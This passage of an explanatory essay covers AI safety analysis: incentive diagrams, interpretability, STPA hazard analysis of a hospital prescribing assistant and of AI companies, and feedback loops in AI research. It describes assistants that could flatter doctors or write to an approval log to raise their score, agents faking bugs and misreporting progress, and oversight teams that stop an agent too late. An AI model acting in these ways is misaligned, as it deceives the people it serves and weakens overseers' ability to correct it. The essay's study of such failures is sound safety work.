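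Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest removing the path by scoring the recommender on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. Changing the real user's opinions then does not raise the recommender's score, as long as the prediction describes the user as she was before the recommender influenced her. In the hospital example, a second doctor could weigh the patient and write an order without seeing the draft, and the assistant would score a point if the two doses matched.

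| What the vendor scores | Path through the first doctor's confidence? | Better choice for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Leave out the red date |
| Right dose given | Yes | Print the red date |
| Match with an independent order | No | Either, since the score is the same |

With the score in the last row, the assistant gains nothing by reassuring the doctor, but it also gains nothing by warning her. A vendor who chose this score would need another way to require the red date, such as a fixed rule in the software.

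A companion rule covers the information that an agent uses. Everitt, Carey and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects her grades, so the best predictions respond to race even though the program isn't given that variable. Gender has no bearing on grades in the example, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. By the same rule, an assistant scored on approvals may gain by taking account of which doctor is on duty, while one scored on matches with an independent order gains nothing from the doctor's name. The analyst therefore has a reason to run the test with different names before she sees any sign of trouble.

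### When the network does not pursue its score

All of this describes an agent that maximises its score. A trained network is a large set of numerical settings that produced good scores during training, and its developers don't choose what else those settings do. If every confident draft in the training data was also correct, a network that learned to sound confident would have scored the same as one that learned to be correct. The difference would show only later, on a patient unlike those in the data.

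Observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal. Abel and colleagues recall a classical result from research on inferring goals from actions: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers therefore add assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, and the goal they find depends on these assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states in its abstract that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

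So a path in the diagram is better evidence of the pressure that training exerts than of what the trained network will do. A missing path doesn't rule out an effect, either. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that their definition ignores side effects, so an assistant with no incentive to make the doctor confident may do so anyway, perhaps because it learned to write from textbooks written in a confident tone.

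The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues compare two diagrams of a learning agent. The coarser one treats the rule for computing the agent's reward as fixed and doesn't show it. The finer one includes the rule as a part of the world that the agent's actions can change, which reveals an incentive to tamper with it. The hospital's diagram has the same weakness as the coarser one because it treats "approval" as a single variable. An analyst who splits it into the doctor's decision and the entry in the approval log may find that the assistant can write to the log, and so can raise its score without involving the doctor.

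### The objection from complex systems

More generally, some AI safety researchers who draw on the study of complex systems argue that analysts who take a system apart, study each piece and combine the results assume that separation leaves the pieces unchanged. That assumption fails when there is enough feedback and interaction, and studying the pieces in pairs doesn't solve the problem. These researchers class neural networks as complex systems because each function in a network is spread over many weak connections set by training rather than by a designer. They also expect people to learn most of such a system's failure modes from experience and testing, because examining its structure won't reveal them.

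The four features of an agent interact in this way. What an agent needs to know depends on its goal, and a good planner may plan to find out more. Suppose the hospital's vendor has scored its assistant on approvals for two years without harm, because the software was too weak to predict how a particular doctor would react. The vendor then installs a stronger language model, which passes every test of medical planning. The old score and the new model each passed the tests people applied to them, but together they can produce drafts that flatter the reader.

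Analysts can still divide a system into parts. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population into those who can catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered, and it reproduces a highly non-linear outbreak because its equations connect the groups. The risk-management company DNV, in *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, criticises safety work that traces unsafe behaviour to single failed components. But the systems approach it recommends also divides a system, sorting it into tiers before modelling how the constituents interact. The critics are right, as Leveson argued, that testing the parts separately is not enough.

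That answer works when somebody knows what the parts are and how they connect. The hospital's analyst knows this about the vendor's software, the doctor and the pharmacist. She may know almost nothing about the inside of the language model, so the objection mostly still holds there. If she draws boxes labelled "goals" and "planning" inside the model, they may reflect only her own vocabulary.

### Where the agent begins and ends

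Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that "is it an agent?" has an answer independent of the person asking. Following earlier work, they say an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer can judge each of these four conditions only after making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine: where to draw the boundary, which causal variables to consider, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call this set of choices a *reference frame*. Under a permissive enough frame, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees counts as having the goal of doing so.

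Suppose the network inside the hospital's assistant never changes after release, but every three months the vendor compares several versions and ships the one with the highest approval rate from doctors. An analyst who draws the boundary around the network alone will find a fixed program that learns nothing from doctors, while one who includes the vendor will find a system that steadily adjusts its drafts to win their approval. Both descriptions are correct, so a regulator who asks whether the assistant learns to please doctors could get either answer.

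Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and offer no formal proof or precise definition of a frame. They also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, but once two people agree to measure it from the platform, one of them can be wrong about it. Some frames also serve a given purpose better than others. To predict how the drafts will change over the next year, the regulator should use the boundary that includes the vendor. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power, in the spirit of Dennett, might guide the choice. Their argument does count against any claim about an AI system's goals that doesn't specify which system the speaker means.

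### Checking the boxes

The best way to answer these doubts is to treat a diagram as a hypothesis and test it, though some components can be tested more thoroughly than others.

Boxes that stand for ordinary software are the easiest, because their connections are written in code. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes how to build a graph of an agent program from its source code. In its opening example, one agent can search the web and hand its work over to another agent that can send email. The two share a memory, and a setting requires approval for every email. A conventional analysis follows function calls and variables, so it can miss these links, which developers declare through the settings of an agent framework. With the graph, an analyst can see a route from a web page to an outgoing email and the one approval step that guards it. The graph covers what the code allows, which may differ from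 what people and programs do once the system is running.

The simplest tests of the language model itself are experiments on its behaviour, such as giving the assistant the same record under several doctors' names. Such a test can show that the drafts depend on the name, but not what inside the model causes the difference. To study that, researchers use *interpretability* methods, which examine a network's internal activity.

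*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines both kinds of test on a language model that moves through a two-dimensional grid towards a goal square. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones, then trained *probes*, small programs meant to read specific information from the network's activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. When the model reasoned before moving, its activity shifted from encoding spatial cues towards encoding the choice of the next action. So something like a "knowledge of the situation" box may exist in this simple setting. But a probe can recover information that the network never uses, so finding the map doesn't prove that the model steers by it.

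To show that a model uses a pattern of internal activity, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, which also published the work. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely, on average, to say it now or later. They call the part of the model's activity that these patterns can account for the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activity.

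They then split the model's internal representation of each concept into the portion inside the J-space and the portion outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped one concept for another before it answered. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped only the J-space portions, and in 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest, which held about 93 per cent of the variation. In another experiment, they replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

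So the model has an internal division that nobody designed, between a small set of concepts it can report and reason with and a much larger body of automatic processing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out that the J-space has no units of its own, since the same units also carry the automatic processing. The division also does not correspond to goals, knowledge and planning. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their method lists the active concepts without showing how the model combines them.

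One of their training experiments is another reason not to draw "what the model says about itself" and "what it does" as separate parts. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to give principled reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed 176 concepts related to ethics and reflection in the trained model, the score rose to 0.22. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, the same kind of suppression undid only part of the improvement, so the rest had a cause they had not identified.

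Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models, but in the same set of commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that his team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is less sure about the finer details. He expects the method to help auditors mainly by suggesting hypotheses, and to miss some important things and raise false alarms about others.

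The hospital's analyst could use it that way if the vendor gave her access. Suppose the word "reassure" kept appearing in the model's internal activity while it drafted orders from old weights. The assistant might be managing the doctor's confidence, or the word might come from a note in the patient's record. She could remove the note and look again, or suppress the concept and see whether the red dates came back. If no suspicious word appeared, she would still need to compare the drafts under different doctors' names, because the method might have missed one.

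## Finding hazards in the way a system is controlled

The hospital's analyst can find out who is able to stop an order, what that person sees before deciding, and whether the decision comes in time, even if she never learns what happens inside the assistant's language model. STPA gives her a procedure for this. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and write scenarios that explain how those actions could happen. The example below follows one control action, the pharmacist's release of an order, through all four steps.

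### Losses and hazards

Suppose the analyst draws the boundary around this one hospital, and the managers and a patients' group agree on two losses:

- L-1: A medicine injures a patient.
- L-2: A patient gets sicker because treatment comes late or not at all.

The analyst then writes down the states of the hospital that could lead to them:

- H-1: A patient is about to receive a dose that does not suit her present condition (leads to L-1).
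- H-2: A patient is without a drug that she needs now (leads to L-2).

Neither hazard mentions the software, the doctor or the pharmacist. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because an analyst who starts from one cause easily overlooks the others. They also advise against the word "unsafe", since "the patient receives an unsafe dose" doesn't specify what would make a dose unsafe. An outdated weight is one way H-1 can occur, so the analyst can list it under H-1 as a sub-hazard.

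The analyst restates each hazard as a *constraint*, a condition that the system must meet. H-1 becomes "every dose that reaches a patient must suit her present condition". She also writes a constraint in case prevention fails: if an unsuitable dose leaves the pharmacy, somebody must notice and stop it before the patient takes it. Nobody in this hospital has that job, so the analyst has identified a problem before drawing any diagrams.

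### Who controls whom, and what they know

A *control structure* is a diagram of who has authority over what. Authority runs down the page, so the managers go at the top and the supply of drugs to the ward at the bottom. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. As a table, the hospital's structure looks like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
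| Managers | Set the number of orders and the staffing | Share of orders that the pharmacist sends back |
| Doctor | Approves, changes or rejects a draft | The draft, and what he sees at the bedside |
| Pharmacist | Releases an order or sends it back | The order on her screen |

An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not mean a message will arrive, that the message will be correct, or that a command will be obeyed.

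To check the feedback, the analyst starts from what each person is responsible for, works out what that person needs to know to do it, and then looks for the information that would tell them. The pharmacist, for example, is responsible for releasing only doses that suit the patient's present condition.

| What the pharmacist needs to know | How she could know it |
|---|---|
| The dose is right for the weight on the order | She recalculates it |
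| The weight on the order is current | She has no way to tell |
| The patient's kidneys can clear the drug | The latest blood test, if the laboratory has reported it |
| The doctor still wants the patient to have the drug | His approval, but no notice if he changes his mind |

The weight in the second row led to the overdose in the first example, where the woman came back twenty kilograms lighter. Here the analyst found the gap just by asking how the pharmacist would notice an old weight. She didn't need to know about the vendor's update or predict that the software would start filling in old weights.

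Engineers at Google report the same experience with software. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a team that drew a control structure of a real system with only four boxes and immediately saw that one controller lacked the feedback it needed to make decisions.

### Four ways for a release to go wrong

An *unsafe control action* is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context if the environment is bad enough. It takes one of four forms, and the analyst applies each form to the action "the pharmacist releases the order".

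| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pharmacist does not release an order when the dose is right and the patient needs it today | H-2 |
| Given wrongly | The pharmacist releases an order when the dose does not suit the patient's present weight | H-1 |
| Given too early | The pharmacist releases an order before the laboratory reports a blood test that will change the dose | H-1 |
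| Given too late | The pharmacist releases an order hours after the patient's dose was due | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon | The pharmacist stops supplying a ten-day course on day five, while the patient still needs it | H-2 |
| Applied too long | The pharmacist keeps supplying a course after the doctor has ended it | H-1 |

(The table has six rows because the wrong time can be early or late, and a continuing action can be too short or too long.)

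The last two rows apply only to an action that continues over time. Releasing a single dose happens at one moment, so the analyst would write "not applicable" in both rows. The rows do apply when one release starts a course that the pharmacy tops up each day. If the hospital's software had separate commands to start and stop the supply, the analyst would record the same dangers as a "stop" command given too early or too late.

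The "not given" row depends on L-2. If the managers had listed only injuries from medicines as losses, a pharmacist who released no medicines would count as safe.

Each entry has to include a context, because the pharmacist should normally release an order. The context must be a fact about the world, not somebody's belief. "When she wrongly thinks the weight is current" would be a mistake, since her belief is only one possible explanation for the release, and the analyst hasn't looked for the others yet.

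The entry stays in the table even though a nurse at the bedside might notice that the dose looks too large, because STPA is a worst-case method and the analyst does not count on any safeguard working. This strictness is useful in a hospital where the doctor and the pharmacist each rely on the other to catch errors. It also adds entries for events that will almost never happen.

Leveson and Thomas call the four forms "provably complete". Even if they are, this means only that any unsafe release will fit somewhere in the table. An analyst who has never heard of kidney tests still won't write the entry about releasing an order before the test result arrives.

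She can also turn these entries into rules, such as "The pharmacist must not release an order when the dose does not suit the patient's present weight." The pharmacist can't follow that rule with the screen she has. If the hospital added it to her instructions without changing the screen, the main effect would be that she got blamed for the next overdose.

### Why would she release it?

A *loss scenario* explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct action could fail to have its effect. Google's engineers, in an article that the computing association USENIX published, sort scenarios by where in the control loop the trouble starts. For an overdose based on an old weight, the analyst might write four:

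- *The controller's decision.* The hospital's procedure tells the pharmacist to recalculate the dose from the weight on the order. With two minutes for each order, she does that and nothing more.
- *The feedback.* Her screen shows the weight without its date, because the assistant passes on only the number.
- *The path of the command.* She sends the order back, but her message waits in a queue while a cabinet on the ward unlocks the drug on the doctor's approval alone.
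- *The controlled process.* She never releases the order, and a nurse takes the drug from the ward's own stock.

In the cabinet and nurse scenarios, the pharmacist does what she should, but the patient is still about to receive the wrong dose. An analyst who stopped at the table of unsafe control actions would have missed both scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas treat a scenario about missing information as unfinished until the analyst has explained why the information is missing, because the fix depends on the reason. If the ward never records when it weighs a patient, for example, redesigning the screen to show a date will achieve nothing. Beginners can get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to guide beginners and partly so that a reviewer can see where scenarios are missing.

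The article in USENIX describes a real loss of this kind. Google runs a program that tracks how much of its computing quota each internal service uses, and cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a smaller quota, as designed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice of it, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect. The engineers say they had put a lot of work into the rule for adjusting quotas but understood the feedback less well, and that they see the same imbalance in many systems. However, they use the outage to explain the method, and the missing warning is easier to find in hindsight.

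### The same hazard under three older methods

An analyst could examine the old weight with a fault tree. She could also use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), listing each component, the ways it could fail and the effects of each failure. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team uses prompts such as "none", "more" and "late" to ask how each step of a process could deviate from what its designers intended.

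Every part of the hospital works as specified in this example, including the vendor's rule of filling in the last weight on record.

| Method | Where the analyst starts | What happens to the old weight |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A component and the ways it can fail | It gets no entry, because the software does what its specification requires |
| HAZOP | A step and its intended result | The team finds it if the intention reads "current weight", and misses it if the intention reads "last weight on record" |
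| Fault tree | An unwanted event | The analyst finds it only if she already thinks of an old weight as a cause of a wrong draft |
| STPA | A control action and the information behind it | The analyst finds it when she asks how the pharmacist knows that the weight is current |

Any of the older methods could also lead to this finding. A good fault-tree analyst could write "software uses an old weight" under "the draft is wrong", and a HAZOP team with an experienced nurse might think of it at once. But the methods prompt people to ask different questions. FMEA prompts them to look for something broken, and nothing is broken in this case.

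Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a real example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines on landing, which it detected through very sensitive sensors in the legs. The legs normally produced false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres above the surface.

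They claim more broadly that in every evaluation comparing STPA with the older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods did and many more, and cost much less. However, they helped develop the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on it. A convincing test would give separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, then compare their findings with problems that later occurred. It would also have to count how many of the extra scenarios were useful, since a worst-case method will nearly always produce the longer list.

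### When an older method is the better choice

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy keeps vaccines in a refrigerator with a main compressor, a spare one and an alarm. The manufacturer knows from thousands of units how often each part fails. With a fault tree, an engineer can calculate how often both compressors and the alarm will be out of order at the same time, and decide whether to buy a third compressor or a better alarm. With STPA she would ask who answers the alarm at night, which is worth asking but doesn't give her a failure rate.

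Leveson and Thomas accept that the assumptions behind the older methods are close enough to true for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build. The methods assume that parts work independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback between them. The refrigerator roughly meets these assumptions unless both compressors are plugged into the same socket, since they could then fail together.

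FMEA is well suited to studying reliability, which is separate from safety. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, assigns FMEA to faults that make a system unreliable but not unsafe, and STPA to dangers that arise when all the system's parts are reliable. If the pharmacy's label printer jams twice a week without harming anyone, the hospital needs a list of the printer's weak parts rather than a study of who has authority over it.

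A control structure also tends to leave out physical position. Leveson and Thomas mention the distance between components and the spread of fire. If the hospital keeps its main computer and the backup in the same basement, the diagram could show them as two separate boxes, even though one flood would destroy both. An engineer walking round with a floor plan would be more likely to notice this.

Analysts can use several methods on one system. The hospital would probably learn most about the assistant's effect on prescribing from STPA, but it should keep the fault tree for the refrigerator.

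### Who holds the controls at an AI company

Frontier AI has few parts with known failure rates, and many worries about it concern oversight. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use the older methods in their study of an AI company, partly because a fault tree has to start from an identifiable event. People could lose control of a system gradually, without any such event.

One method Carlucci and colleagues used instead was *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), a relative of STPA for use before a detailed design exists. It requires a document that describes who is supposed to control what. AI developers don't publish one, so they wrote one for their generic company from public sources. They then asked whether each control loop was complete, whether the responsibilities were adequate, and whether the controllers could coordinate. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

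Most of the detail in the public record concerns monitoring and enforcement. There is much less about who sets the policy. Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions with no named owner:

- looking after the policy on who has access
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising the results every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a system's use
- reporting incidents

They also found four enforcement mechanisms, including access control, for which the sources did not specify who writes the rules. Reviewers check changes to the company's code one at a time, so unless someone is responsible for the rules, nobody has the job of noticing that many small changes have together loosened them.

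The documents mention restricting a system but don't make clear who would do it. They name no one with the power to pause it, which fits the finding that a named controller could widen the use of an AI model, including by deploying it temporarily before an audit, but none could narrow it.

The hospital could have the same gap. Suppose its policy reads "the managers may increase the number of orders" and, further down, "the number will be reduced if checking suffers", without making anyone responsible for reducing it. A pharmacist who fell behind would have to persuade the managers to reduce the number, when they have been reading her falling rate of returned orders as good news.

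A control may exist even if public documents don't mention it, but Carlucci and colleagues give more weight to the omission of risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because these correspond to legal duties that outsiders should be able to verify. Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that a control works because a document names its owner, who may lack the time or information to act.

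To narrow the uncertainty, they compared the requirements from their analysis with other evidence, such as research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reports. They marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and turned each unknown into a specific request for disclosure. This seems the best way to use the method from outside a company. A developer can answer "Who can order a pause, and what does that person see?" in two sentences, and a refusal would also be informative.

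For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues included only three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and an AI agent that writes code. One unsafe control action they identified is that the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the team recognises the problem but has to go through an approval procedure that takes too long. In another, the warning sits in a queue. No part has failed in either scenario, and testing the AI model alone would reveal neither.

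### Loss of control as a control problem

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) had a more general aim in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*. (STAMP is the account of accidents on which Leveson based STPA.) They wanted to give people who run systems containing AI a set of prompts for each part of the control loop, linking known characteristics of AI to ways people could lose control. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

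Part of their motive was that researchers mean very different things by "loss of control". Some mean that a powerful system suddenly escapes from a laboratory, while others mean that society slowly comes to depend on AI. Barrett and colleagues also point out that some writers regard losing control as a harm in itself, which STPA would call a loss, and others as a state that may lead to harm, which it would call a hazard. An analyst who treats it as a loss has to prevent it even where nobody would get hurt, whereas a hazard counts only when it could lead to one of the other losses on the list. Carlucci and colleagues treated it as a loss to the company.

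The prompts cover a fairly simple case, with one controller and one controlled process in everyday operation. Barrett and colleagues leave out systems of many AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and systems with no single controller. They do not address alignment (giving an AI system the goals that its developers intend) or whether anyone should build more capable systems. They say it is an open question whether the framework could apply to an AI with human-level general abilities, and that no evidence on this can exist yet.

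These limits exclude much of what worries people most about advanced AI. The study is more useful for systems that organisations already run, where the person meant to be supervising may have stopped paying attention. It also doesn't independently support the work of Carlucci and colleagues, because Sean Fillingham co-wrote both papers.

In an earlier proposal, *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) considered a language model that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than a hundred pages. He noted that there was plenty of general advice and software for AI safety, but that a team still had to work out which of it mattered for its own use; starting from losses is one way to do this.

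### What it costs and what it finds

Google has published the most useful figures on how much work an analysis takes, though they are rough. The article in USENIX puts the effort at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and reports that the analyses of some of the company's most complex systems found hundreds of scenarios. It doesn't give a number for each system, or estimate how many of the scenarios would ever have caused an outage.

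A small analysis can be much quicker. In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes a planned program that would update road closures in Google Maps by comparing each new list of closures with the previous one and adding whatever had changed. The developers had already approved this design. In an hour and a half with Klein, they found "something like three" gaps. One was that if the program failed to add a closure, the next comparison would show no change, so the closure would never appear and Maps would send drivers down a road closed for a parade.

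Klein calls himself a convert who used to hate the method, and Google's accounts mostly describe successes, which leaves out how many findings were useless and whether an ordinary review would have caught the same flaws. Still, the road-closure flaw is specific enough for any programmer to check, and the people who knew the design best had missed it.

Learning the method takes more time than these figures suggest. Holthaus writes that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, mainly because they found it hard to choose the right level of abstraction. A three-day workshop on all four steps filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google has since switched to short recordings with homework. A hospital trying the method for the first time without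 an expert's help should therefore expect to take longer than Google's experienced teams.

### A list without likelihoods

At the end of an STPA, the hospital's analyst has six unsafe releases and several scenarios for each, some of which may never happen. She does not know which are most likely, and she has examined only one control action. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate their candidate scenarios and another instance of it to group them. They warn that this can skew the choice of scenarios and does not guarantee full coverage.

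On the strictest view, likelihood doesn't matter, because every loss on the list is unacceptable and the designers must deal with every way it could happen. Jeffrey Snover, Klein's colleague at Google, attributes this view to the method's founders at MIT and thinks it right for a nuclear plant but unworkable for commercial software. Klein's team instead considers how many ways a loss could happen and, above all, how much each remedy would cost. Klein's reason is that accurate probabilities are very hard to get without many past cases.

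If the hospital ranked remedies by cost, displaying the date of the weight on the pharmacist's screen would come near the top, since it is cheap and deals with a scenario that people can easily picture. Hiring a second pharmacist would come near the bottom, even if old weights never turned up in orders and a second pharmacist would prevent most of the injuries. The analyst could improve the ranking by counting how often old weights appeared in last year's orders. Rushed checking would be harder to rank, because the table treats the pharmacist's two minutes as fixed, and the managers shorten them each time they raise the number of orders.

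## Modelling feedback over time

To predict how the checking will change as the managers keep adding orders, the analyst can sketch the feedback loops and then put numbers on them.

### Drawing the loops

A *causal loop diagram* shows quantities joined by arrows, each marked with a plus or a minus. A plus means that the two quantities move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. The hospital's familiar loop of volume and checking runs through the managers' statistics:

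orders per day → (−) minutes per order → (+) share of errors caught → (+) recorded error rate → (−) managers' confidence in the assistant → (+) orders per day.

To find out what a loop does, the analyst counts its minus signs. An even number, as here, makes a *reinforcing loop*, which strengthens a change, and an odd number makes a *balancing loop*, which weakens it. The hospital has a balancing loop too, and it runs through the patients:

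orders per day → (−) minutes per order → (+) share of errors caught → (−) errors that reach patients → (+) injury reports → (−) orders per day.

With enough injuries, the managers would cut the volume. But the diagram doesn't show how many injuries that would take, or how far the other loop would have pushed the volume by then.

Sketches like this are still useful for collecting what different people know. Koessler and Schuett recommend a similar technique, causal mapping, to AI companies, partly because people can contribute to a map remotely and anonymously. A pharmacist who would never tell the managers in person that the checks have become hasty might be willing to add this to an anonymous map.

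### Stocks, flows and delays

A *stock* is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the orders waiting in the pharmacy. A *flow* is the rate at which something enters or leaves it. Suppose the hospital has hired more pharmacists, who now have 1,600 minutes a day between them for checking. A full check takes five minutes, so they can complete 320 a day. If 400 drafts arrive each day and the pharmacists insist on full checks, the queue grows by 80 orders a day. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.)

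Plus and minus signs can mislead when an arrow leads into a stock, as the system dynamics researcher George Richardson pointed out in 1986. If the managers cut the drafts from 400 to 350 a day, the queue of waiting orders still grows by 30 a day, because it shrinks only when fewer than 320 drafts arrive. A reader could wrongly take a plus between "drafts per day" and "orders waiting" to mean that any cut in drafts would shorten the queue.

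In practice the pharmacists would not let the queue grow, because patients are waiting for their drugs. They would shorten each check to four minutes, which gets them through exactly 400 orders. This is also a balancing loop, and a sensible one, but it hides the overload from the managers because no orders are late.

A *delay* is the time an effect takes to travel along an arrow. The recorded error rate reaches the managers at the end of each month. News of an injury may take much longer, since somebody has to notice the injury, trace it to a drug and file a report.

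### What the managers see

Suppose 2 per cent of the drafts still contain an error when they reach the pharmacy, whatever the volume. With five minutes for each order, the pharmacists catch 90 per cent of the errors, and with four minutes they catch 80 per cent. The last two rows of the table assume that the share caught keeps falling by ten percentage points for each minute lost.

| Orders a day | Minutes each | Errors in the drafts | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Recorded error rate |
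|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 1.8% |
| 400 | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 500 | 3.2 | 10 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.4% |
| 600 | 2.7 | 12 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.3% |

When the volume rises from 300 to 400 orders a day, the recorded error rate falls from 1.8 to 1.6 per cent, because it counts only the errors that somebody caught. The managers read this as improvement and add more orders, but the number of errors that reach patients has risen from 0.6 to 1.6 a day.

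The delay makes this worse. If the managers add 100 orders every month and injury reports take two months to arrive, the reports from when the volume was 400 orders reach them when it is already 600. They read about the effects of 1.6 escaped errors a day while four a day are getting through. Even if they stop adding orders, the reports will keep getting worse for two more months, and the managers may conclude that stopping didn't help.

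### How much a loop adds

The effect of a reinforcing loop depends on its *gain*, which is how much further change each unit of change causes when it comes back round. Call it *r*. One unit of change causes *r* more units on the next round, then *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

Suppose every 100 extra orders improve the figures enough for the managers to add another 50. Then *r* is 0.5, and an initial increase of 100 eventually becomes 200. In the table above, the managers add another 100 for every 100 extra orders, so *r* is 1 and nothing in that loop would stop the increases. The injury reports might stop them, or the hospital might run out of patients who need drugs.

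The formula becomes very sensitive as *r* approaches 1.

| *r* | Total effect of one unit | Total if the true *r* is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | No limit |

An analyst who measures a gain of 0.5 with an error of 0.05 has a usable estimate of the total effect. With the same error at 0.95, she can't tell whether the effect will level off at ten times the original change or grow forever. Watching for a few rounds may not help much. After five rounds, counting the original change as the first, the total is 4.1 times the original change if the gain is 0.9 and 5.1 times if it is 1.01, even though the first total will level off at 10 and the second will keep growing.

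### AI research that speeds up AI research

Many AI researchers worry about a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI models, points out that people use the term for anything from a slight feedback effect to fully autonomous growth. A loop of this kind drives the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superhuman AI.

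In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would still accelerate if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

The stock in their basic model is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. New discoveries are the flow that adds to the stock. In one feedback loop, past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are to make, and in the other, they produce more capable AI, which helps to make the next ones.

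Each arrow has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 per cent. To get the strength of a loop, the analyst multiplies the elasticities along it, and then she adds the loops together. Acceleration is self-sustaining when

(efficiency → discoveries) + (efficiency → capabilities) × (capabilities → discoveries) > 1.

At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, it still grows, but the rate falls over time unless somebody adds researchers or computers.

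To quantify this condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three factors whose product must exceed 1. They set the first, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much capability a gain in efficiency brings. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and find that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity, which must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

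Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, which would make the true strength lower still.

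### How firm is "not yet"?

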